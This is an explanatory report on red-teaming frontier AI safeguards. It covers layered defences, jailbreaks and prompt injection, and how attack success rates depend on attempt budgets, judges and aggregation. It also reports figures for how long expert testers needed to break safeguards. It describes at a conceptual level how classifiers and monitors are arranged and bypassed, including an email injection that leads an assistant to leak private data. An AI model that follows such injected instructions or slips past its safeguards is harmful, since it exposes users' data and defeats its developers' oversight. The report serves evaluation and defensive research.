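# Who should red-team frontier AI safeguards, and how to interpret attack success rates

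## What does a red team test when it tests an AI model's safeguards?

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The practice came to artificial intelligence from the military and computer security. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains it with the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its own vault. The bank first needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what skill, access and resources they have. A burglar who climbs past the alarms needs rope and lockpicks, while a swindler who talks a clerk into opening the door needs the staff files. Testing the vault against the burglar doesn't show whether it would be safe from the swindler.

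The strongest AI models can find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use such flaws to break in. They can also help with laboratory work that might serve a weapon. The same abilities help defenders repair software and scientists study disease, so developers mostly leave them in the model and add safeguards, which are any measures that keep people from using the model for harm. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets it to do what the safeguards should prevent. Safeguard red-teaming is the deliberate search for jailbreaks and other ways past the safeguards, so that the developer can measure the weaknesses and fix them.

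In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, which made the difference between a model's abilities and its safeguards unusually easy to see. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic said at launch that Claude Mythos 5, released to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, was the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas.

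### From a harmful request to a harmful result

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to turn an unpatched flaw in a popular browser into a working attack. Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards against such a request.

The first obstacle is our user's account. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber capabilities for people and organisations it has vetted through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and our user is not one of them. If OpenAI's systems already rate the account as higher risk, the model also refuses a wider range of requests than it would for other people.

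The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for Astra on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models.

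If the model starts to answer anyway, classifiers can still block the answer. These are separate automated systems that look for dangerous content in the user's messages, the model's output, or the model's internal activity while it writes. For some higher-risk uses of Astra, one kind of classifier monitors that internal activity and pauses the text being sent to the user when a harmful answer seems likely. A second check then blocks the answer or lets it continue. All conversations also pass through a fast classifier that identifies only the topic and sends anything it flags as biology or cybersecurity to a slower model, which is trained to sort answers by type of threat and block the high-risk ones. Fable 5 has a similar two-stage system, but on most interfaces an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

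Classifiers can greatly reduce the success of jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. Classifiers also miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", meaning that the company deliberately sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so more programmers with harmless questions are refused.

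If the browser request gets through all of this, account monitoring remains. OpenAI passes accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human one. It may then tighten the settings, cut off particular capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. Repeated suspicious attempts can count against an account. A ban can't take back an answer the user already has, but it can stop a project that needs many more.

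How much protection each layer adds depends on whether the layers fail for the same reasons. If one way of disguising a request gets past both the model and the classifier, the classifier has added little. OpenAI says it trains Astra's biology refusals separately from the classifiers for this reason.

### Capability tests, safeguard tests and prompt-injection tests

In a capability test, evaluators switch the safeguards off and measure what the model can do. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one such test starts from known crashes in an old version of Firefox's code, run without the browser's outer defences. Mythos 5 built a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The test is a good measure of the capabilities that the safeguards have to guard against misuse, but it doesn't measure whether the safeguards work.

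Running an exploit-writing benchmark with the safeguards switched on doesn't make it a red-team test of those safeguards. On another such benchmark, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. That result is somewhat reassuring, but a benchmark presents its task openly, and a real attacker would try to hide it.

A safeguard test needs an attacker who is trying to get past the safeguards. It also needs tasks the model is able to do, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the model wasn't capable enough. Anthropic therefore built a set of offensive tasks that its older models could usually finish, and ran an automated attacker against several models. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, each with its ordinary safeguards in place. It got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. Since the tasks were the same and Fable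 5 is the more capable model, the drop must come from the safeguards.

The same model can seem low-risk on one kind of result and high-risk on the other. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models. GPT-5.5 failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. In a separate exercise, the institute's experts found a jailbreak that drew out prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of the risk, which depends on both what the model can do and how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

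Many exercises test a model with only some of its safeguards on. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the versions a company can give its testers. An early copy without protections is useful for learning about raw ability, but it will behave differently from the finished product. A late copy with refusals and classifiers may still lack the account enforcement that users will meet. Only the live product has every protection, and by then it is already available to the public. Testers sometimes want some protections off. When the UK institute examined OpenAI's biology safeguards, for example, the company switched off some of them so that the team could probe individual parts. OpenAI's 91.5% is also a partial result, because the company tested the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in use.

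Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking, although the two are often mentioned together. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. CSET gives the example of a company's AI assistant that can read and send email and has access to private data. An outsider sends a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and sends the outsider the data. The employee only asked for help with the inbox, so there is no harmful user request to refuse. The same can happen when an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, opens a web page or a file.

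Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such testing, tried 1,810 selected injection attacks on Astra. It put the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts at 8.5%, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. A business that wants to let an agent loose on its email should care about that figure. It has no bearing on whether a malicious customer can get an exploit out of Astra. (OpenAI muddies the water a little by also speaking of "direct" prompt injection, where it is the user who tries to override the developer's instructions.)

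### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of prohibited requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's work, Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information out of a model, as opposed to getting it to say something toxic once.

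The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of its biology safeguards because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help to fix problems along the way. An attacker whose project needs thirty answers may have to find a new narrow jailbreak for each one, and every failed attempt gives the monitoring system another chance to detect the account. The attacker would need to find a universal jailbreak only once. It would also be more useful to other people, who could use it for their own projects.

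A jailbreak is universal only relative to a list of requests, however. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak was universal over the cyber queries that OpenAI provided, but that result doesn't show how it would have done on biology. A narrow jailbreak can still be serious. Anthropic would raise the jailbreak's severity rating for a single output if that output were, for instance, a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software. The least serious jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin, where the user gets past the classifier but obtains something that was probably harmless anyway.

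### What an attack success rate counts

Most results in this field are reported as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeed under a stated set of requests, number of attempts and criterion of success. The rate depends on these conditions as well as on the model, as a small made-up example shows.

An attack success rate (ASR) can change even when the model and the attacker stay the same. If an attacker gets one try at each of ten prohibited requests and the model answers three, the ASR is 30%. If the attacker gets five tries per request and needs only one to work, six requests succeed and the ASR is 60%. Suppose the first judge only checked that the model had not refused, and a stricter judge also requires the answer to be correct and useful. Four of the six successes no longer count, and the ASR drops to 20%. Replacing three of the unsuccessful requests with milder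 ones, which the model answers well, raises it to 50%. Turning on a classifier that had been off in all the earlier tests leaves only one successful request, for an ASR of 10%.

Every ASR therefore depends on the requests, the attempt budget, the judge and the version of the system. Davies reports that his team took about five hours to jailbreak a model on a narrow class of biological requests, and about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model on other harmful topics. When any one success is enough, a larger attempt budget, meaning more tries, time or money for each goal, can raise the ASR but not lower it.

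The judge is often another AI model. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and found that over half of the evaluation tools among them used AI judges, but the documentation didn't discuss how reliable the scores were. Even a careful judge has to decide what counts as a refusal. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse. That figure includes "soft" refusals, in which the model replies but a jury of models classifies the reply as not really answering the request.

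A product can change from one version to the next while its name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an updated classifier that blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than the one used at launch, so a biology score from launch week applies to the old classifier.

### Three accounts of one model

Before Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, a public contest with prize money drew about 100,000 attempts on its cyber safeguards, which Anthropic estimates took roughly 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but participants found two narrow ones, both on simpler tasks. The same system card that reports these results includes a statement from the UK institute, whose testers needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI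 Jailbreak* recounts that shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that the model was "liberated" and posted screenshots. Before the end of June, the prominent security blog Schneier on Security presented the jailbreak as fact in the headline *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026).

The three accounts are compatible. The public contestants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, without the access needed to automate their attacks, and the prize was for completing whole offensive tasks. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. The institute's experts worked on the launch version and first reported getting single answers from the model. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a complete long one. They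 warned against treating the hours they spent as a measure of how strong the safeguards were.

Pliny's screenshots concern another layer, the model's own refusals. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information from public sources. Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of that, but it also conceded that users can get nearly any large language model to continue past its refusals, and said that its separate classifiers against the worst uses had held. So Pliny could be right about the refusals and Anthropic about the classifiers. Davies had described this kind of confusion, saying that safeguards look weak on Twitter and strong in some company papers, and that outsiders have a hard time telling what is going on.

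## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Companies and researchers compare attack success rates (ASRs) to rank models, to show that a new safeguard helped, or to argue that one jailbreak method beats another. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), argues that the evidence often doesn't support these conclusions, even when the arithmetic is correct. The paper uses a medical analogy. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about the gap because of what it implies for future patients. If the trial had counted two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, the comparison would not be valid, however many patients took part. Published ASRs often differ in this way, and readers miss it because both numbers have the same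 name.

### What a success rate estimates

Testers run a limited set of attacks and count how many succeed. The count covers only those attacks, but anyone who uses it to conclude that one model is safer than another is estimating the probability that attacks of a certain kind succeed against each model. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to define that probability first, in what they call a probabilistic threat model. Unlike an ordinary threat model, it also states how common the attackers' different goals are.

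Three of the definition's four parts are the concept, the context and the conditions. The concept is what counts as success. In theory this is a rule that gives the right verdict on every response, and the judge in an actual test only approximates it. The context is the range of goals that attackers have, which the tester's list of requests should sample fairly. The conditions cover the attacker's resources, knowledge and constraints, such as whether the attacker can practise on the target model or has to develop attacks on a different one.

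The last part, aggregation, is the rule for combining individual attempts into one number. If a tester tries ten attacks on each of 100 requests, the ASR might be the share of all 1,000 attempts that worked, the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked, or the success rate of the single best attack across all 100 requests. These numbers can differ greatly. They have no settled names, and even the label "Top-1" has different meanings in different papers.

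A comparison of two attack success rates is sound if it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, meaning the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year survival rate fails this condition. The second is measurement validity, meaning each rate must accurately measure its own probability. Using the same procedure both times doesn't guarantee this. If the test questions have leaked into a newer model's training data, the newer result is invalid even though the test hasn't changed. Running more trials doesn't fix the problem, because it only narrows the confidence interval, which accounts only for random sampling error.

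This standard is hard to meet because nobody knows the true mix of malicious requests that a chatbot receives. Most published rates are instead measured on a list of requests that somebody wrote. Such a list can be good enough to compare two models tested on it, but it is a poor basis for claims about how often real attacks succeed. Some red-teaming doesn't need a rate. One good example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, as the Microsoft researchers accept.

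### Many tries against one

The clearest mismatch they found is in an earlier study that compared two jailbreak methods, Generation Exploitation and Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses to every request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient spent 500 steps preparing each attack and then drew one response.

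If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a request that the model answers once in a hundred tries, a method with 392 draws therefore has a 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, chance of success, compared with 1% for a method with one draw. A fairer test would also have given Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 chances, taken from the 500 steps of its search.

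Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the study on two Llama 2 models, with 100 requests and 49 settings for how the model samples its words. They drew 49 responses for each request at each setting. The success rate of a single try stayed near 20% at nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, and a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries. This evidence suggests that the original study's claim that some settings make models more vulnerable is mostly true for attackers who try repeatedly.

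Their last experiment used no jailbreak. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method against the same model, with about 50 tries per request, and less than 60% for most of the others. Its no-jailbreak baseline was only 31%, but with a single try per request. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. The gap between 83% and less than 60% is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that most of the methods were less effective than repeating the unchanged request 50 times.

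Another problem with the same 160 requests is that many aren't harmful. One asks how adult websites charge for subscriptions. The comparison study had reported success rates above 80% for "political activities" on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. The Microsoft researchers checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found that complying with one would clearly break it, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Answering such requests doesn't make a model unsafe, and a high success rate in the category doesn't measure whether the model would help manipulate an election. Readers also can't conclude that models guard against political misuse less well than, for example, hate speech, because nobody has checked that the requests in the two categories are equally difficult.

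### From one attempt to a hundred

Some developers now publish rates for several attempt budgets, which makes the rates much easier to compare. In late 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 included results from Agent Red Teaming, Gray Swan's benchmark for agents that use software tools. Gray Swan had picked attacks that worked on several models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

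Starting from Claude's 4.7% for one attempt, the formula for independent attempts predicts about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, which differs from the measured rates. There is also a gap for Gemini 3 Pro, which went from 12.5% for one attempt to 60.7% for ten and 92.0% for a hundred, where the formula predicts 74% and practically 100%. The Gemini figures come from the programmer Simon Willison's transcription of Anthropic's launch chart.

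The most likely explanation is that some targets are much harder than others. The formula treats 4.7% as the chance of success against every target, when it is only an average. The first few attempts succeed against the easy targets, and the remaining attempts go to targets where success is very rare. Unequal difficulty always puts the curve below the formula's prediction. The published figures closely fit a simple hypothetical population in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63 of every 100 targets and no chance against the other 37. The table compares this with a second hypothetical population, in which the chance is 7.8% against 60 targets and 0.08% against the other 40.

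| Attempts per target | Formula, all targets equal | Reported for Opus 4.5 | 63 weak targets, 37 immune | 60 weak targets, 40 nearly immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100% | no figure | 63% | 82% |

Both populations match the reported results, but their attack success rates differ by almost 20 percentage points at 1,000 attempts, so readers can't reliably extend a published curve past the largest number of attempts tested.

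Attempts can also depend on one another. If ten variants of an attack fail for the same reason, the eleventh will probably fail too, which flattens the curve further. An attacker who learns from each failure steepens it, and could in principle do better than the formula predicts. For coding environments, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks as it goes. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, it succeeded on 0.3% of single attempts and, given 200 attempts, in 10.0% of cases. The formula predicts 45%, so the differences between targets apparently outweighed any gain from refining the attacks.

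Two attack success rates can measure different things even when the attacker gets the same number of attempts. Anthropic also gave an attacker 100 attempts per environment against Claude's browser extension, and reported 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. This is the share of all attacks the model encountered that succeeded, while the earlier 63% is the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, so the gap between them doesn't show a huge improvement.

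Newer figures are lower, but they come from a different test. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company dropped the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had been close to the best possible score for several releases. The replacement, which Gray Swan built with the UK institute, its American counterpart and several developers, has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 selected attacks. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 2.0%. The corresponding figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

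Both the attacks and the scenarios changed between the test that gave 33.6% within ten attempts and the one that gave 2.0% within 15, so the difference doesn't measure Claude's progress over those eight months. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is much better, because both were given the new test without extra safeguards. The comparison with Sol is weaker, because Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include additional protections. Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because the attacks came from a competition in which contestants had attacked that model.

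OpenAI's results for Sol show how much the choice of attacks can matter. OpenAI reported a 27.0% chance of success within 15 attempts against Sol, and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan ran that test too, but with 1,810 attacks. For the same number of attempts, Sol's rate is 20.0% in one company's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so a buyer can't directly compare Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0%. A rough comparison is possible using Sol as a reference. Astra's rate was a little under a third of Sol's, and Opus 5's was a tenth, which hints that Opus 5 is harder to hijack, provided the two sets of attacks were similar.

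Even within one table, the aggregation can decide which model looks better. In the July coding test, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking and no extra safeguards, Opus 5 gave way to 0.56% of attempts, which sounds negligible, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. After Anthropic turned on its detectors for injected instructions, Opus 5 gave way to 0.18% of attempts in 4 scenarios, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.09% in 5 scenarios. Sonnet looks twice as safe per attempt and slightly less safe per scenario. (A difference of one scenario is of course no basis for choosing a model.)

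Anthropic describes this threat model as deliberately permissive. A real attacker doesn't know the target's exact set-up, and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. But the test was easier for Opus 5 in one respect, because the attacker had practised on earlier models and then transferred its attacks.

### When the judge is wrong

All these calculations assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. In practice, a judge misses some successes and counts some failures as successes. If the true success rate is a, and the judge catches a share t of the successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, the reported rate will on average be t × a + f × (1 − a).

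If 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the true success rate is 5%. A judge that catches 90% of successes will find 45 of them. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 failures, it will add 95 false alarms. The reported rate will then be 14%, and about two-thirds of the 140 reported successes will be false. If the developer improves the safeguards and the true rate drops to 1%, the same judge will produce a reported rate of 10.8%, and the reported rate would be 10% even if no attempt succeeded. A reader might therefore mistake a fivefold improvement for noise.

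Testers who know the judge's error rates can recover the true success rate by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by t − f. In the example, 0.04 divided by 0.80 gives the true 5%. But the error rates vary with the model and the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge mostly misses successes on the first and mostly raises false alarms on the second. They also cite actual results from an earlier jailbreak study in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. The success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge.

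False positives also accumulate with the number of attempts. Suppose an attack counts as successful if the judge flags any one of the model's responses. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, the measured success rate after ten attempts will be about 65%, even against a model that never complies.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the judge matters in Garak, a popular open-source program that runs ready-made attacks on a model and reports a success rate for each category. They ran 25 categories against three models, with up to 100 prompts per category and three repeats, for about 23,000 responses. Two judges then marked the same responses. One was Garak's own detectors, which mostly look for fixed words and patterns, and the other was Grok 4.1, a language model given general instructions for recognising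 a successful attack. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in the worst.

To estimate which judge was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the responses in the 22 unstable categories. Garak's detectors agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time, although the detectors did better than Grok in four categories. These figures depend on the accuracy of GPT-5.2 itself, which agreed with a human annotator on 93% of a sample of 200. The study also reports that success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. The researchers based this range on how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, so it is a worst case in which every disagreement goes in the same direction.

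Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found smaller differences in a similar experiment. They applied eight judges from published research to the same 1,040 responses, which came from one attack on two older Llama models. By human labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, which is no real difference. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One widely used classifier found Llama 2 more vulnerable (4.4%, against 1.9% for Llama 3), while OpenAI's moderation tool found Llama 3 more vulnerable (7.7%, against 3.5% for Llama 2). The classifier missed many responses that supplied the fake news or fake reviews requested, and the moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

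Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. When a model answers a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, one judge may see misinformation and another a joke. The researchers' review of 76 red-teaming papers found that 23 didn't define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition. Most of the others borrowed a definition or left it to the judge. Even when a judge scores every response from 1 to 5, someone has to decide which scores count as successful attacks. For the same set of scores, the ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% when only 5s did.

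All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, most of them plain failures, and disagreed on the other 112. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines such difficult cases, using human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four commonly used safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time. The judges would do much better over a whole test, where most responses are obvious refusals, but an ASR counts the flagged responses as successes. In one comparison, a method that makes up to 10,000 tries per request looked like the strongest attack, but it was the weakest once the paper corrected for false alarms.

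Taking a vote among several judges does not fix judging errors, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong answer. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses to a request before counting that request as broken.

Large differences can still be meaningful despite these problems. Wan and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack, and its success rate was 58 to 91 points higher than the other attack's under all eight of their judges. A reader can trust a gap that large without knowing much about the judge, but a three-point gap between two models scored by different judges is very weak evidence of a real difference.

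### What zero successes show

Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be above zero. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, all 300 fail with probability (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. If n attempts all fail, the bound is roughly 3/n.

Even if the success rate is bounded at 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 300 attempts of the same kind could have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

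The number of separate targets matters as well as the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. If those are a fair sample of what browser agents meet, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3% of scenarios. That is a strong result, but it still allows for many successful attacks on a product with millions of users. The zero for Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when the model with extended thinking withstood 200 attempts per scenario in a computer-use test, was much weaker evidence. The other 200-attempt rates in Anthropic's table are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests the test had only 14 scenarios. Zero out of 14 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

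Anthropic called that benchmark saturated and promised stronger attacks. In February 2026 it released Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat found much higher attack success rates in the new system card. With extended thinking, a graphical interface and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The model may have become weaker or the attacker may have improved, but nobody could have predicted either from the earlier result of zero.

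The calculation applies only to more attempts of the same kind, not to an attacker who studies the failures and invents something new. The 2,000 failed submissions in the private contest on Claude Fable 5 would give an upper bound of 0.15% on the success rate if each were an independent draw from everything a future attacker might try. But contestants submit many variants of the same idea, so the 2,000 submissions may contain only a few dozen separate ideas, and the idea that eventually works may not be among them.

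### What a published rate must state

Wan and colleagues ask researchers to publish the criterion for harm, the judge's instructions and version, and the cutoff. Chouldechova and colleagues add a defined threat model, and the judge's error rates for each model and attack method. With the attempt counts and the raw numbers, that makes a fairly short list of facts without which a reader can't use an ASR:

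- **Requests:** how many there were, who chose them, and whether a full answer to each would really be harmful.
- **System:** the exact version, the date of the test, and which safeguards were on.
- **Attacker:** a person or a program, with what access, and whether the attacker could adapt to this system or only reuse attacks from others.
- **Attempts:** how many the attacker had per request, and whether the rate is a share of attempts or a share of requests with at least one success.
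- **Judge:** the criterion, version and cutoff, and how often the judge misses successes and flags failures in a human-checked sample from the same model and attack.
- **Counts:** the number of successes and trials for each attempt budget, and the number of separate requests behind them.

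## How much skill, time and money does it take to break current safeguards?

By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. If success means finding one, the institute's success rate is 100% for every system, whether the jailbreak took minutes to find or most of a day. Its red team therefore also reports the time to jailbreak, which is the number of hours skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak. Attackers have to put in those hours themselves or pay someone else to, so the measure gives at least a rough idea of the time or money an attack takes.

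### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how long it took to jailbreak two leading models, released six months apart, into answering requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. An expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. UKTN (2025), a British technology news site, described the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

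The two times are for different tasks, however. On the earlier model, the tester found and applied an attack that was already public, while on the later one the tester had to develop a new attack. That is real progress, and Davies, who leads the red team, said he would have been very happy to hear of it six months earlier. But not everyone who attacks the later model will need seven hours, because a person who gets hold of the finished attack only has to copy it, which took ten minutes on the earlier model. AISI also doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made both, so some of the gap may be a difference between companies.

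Among the latest models that Davies's team had tested, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. An attacker can choose among them, so the five hours only matter if the easier models aren't capable enough for the job. The choice of topic matters even more. The model that took five hours to jailbreak on biology took ten minutes on other topics. AISI also found that some models answer certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

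### Why some models are harder to break

AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Using data from a public attack competition that it ran with Gray Swan, it compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA score account for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. Davies recalls that when he started this work, people thought smarter models might understand what an attacker was doing and refuse, and AISI made the comparison to test that idea. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the separate model that monitors it is much weaker.

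AISI concludes that the gains came mostly from the effort companies put into building and testing defences. The low correlation weakens the rival explanation but doesn't prove this one. The contrast between five hours and ten minutes on a single model is better evidence, because the model's capability is the same in both cases. Effort isn't the only reason for that contrast, though. AISI points out that companies can more easily block a topic with few harmless uses, and dangerous biology probably has fewer than most.

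Newer results from OpenAI show the same pattern. GPT-6 Luna, a fast and cheap model released in September 2026, scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's tests for a high level of biological capability. But Luna refused 73.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts about high-risk biology, while Sol refused 5.8%. The main reason is probably the robustness training that OpenAI introduced with the GPT-6 models. The direction of the gap is more reliable than its size, because the prompts came from attackers targeting earlier GPT models, and OpenAI warns that Luna may also be refusing more legitimate requests.

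### The figures for 2026 models

Judging by their titles, none of the red-team posts AISI lists up to 23 November 2026 gives an updated comparison of jailbreak times. The more recent figures come from tests of individual models, mostly on cybersecurity.

AISI needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of jailbreak testing by AISI and fixes by OpenAI. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI also needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for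 single answers on Claude Fable 5.

GPT-6 Astra may be harder to break, but OpenAI's account of its safeguard tests includes no figure from AISI for the hours needed. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack had to unlock prohibited behaviour and leave the model able to do the work, which OpenAI checked with an exploit-writing benchmark. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced some help with exploits, and the company added mitigations. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the four organisations worked, so their failure can't be compared with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

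### Contest hours and computer hours

The public contest before Fable 5's release took roughly 1,000 hours and produced two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. That is about 500 hours per narrow jailbreak, which makes the safeguards look far stronger than AISI's few hours do.

Contest hours and expert hours aren't interchangeable. The contest's roughly 100,000 attempts averaged 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick. If 500 people each spend two hours on a model, most of them will try the same obvious ideas, and nobody will reach the ideas that come after a full day's work. An expert who spends seven hours on one system can build on each failure. Contestants also couldn't automate their attacks. A contest is a good test of whether casual attackers will get through, but their total hours are a poor guide to how long a specialist would need.

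Automation replaces some of the human work with computing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes four of the institute's experts trying to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot that kept refusing. They used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Expert hours therefore don't measure all the work, and a program may be doing much of it.

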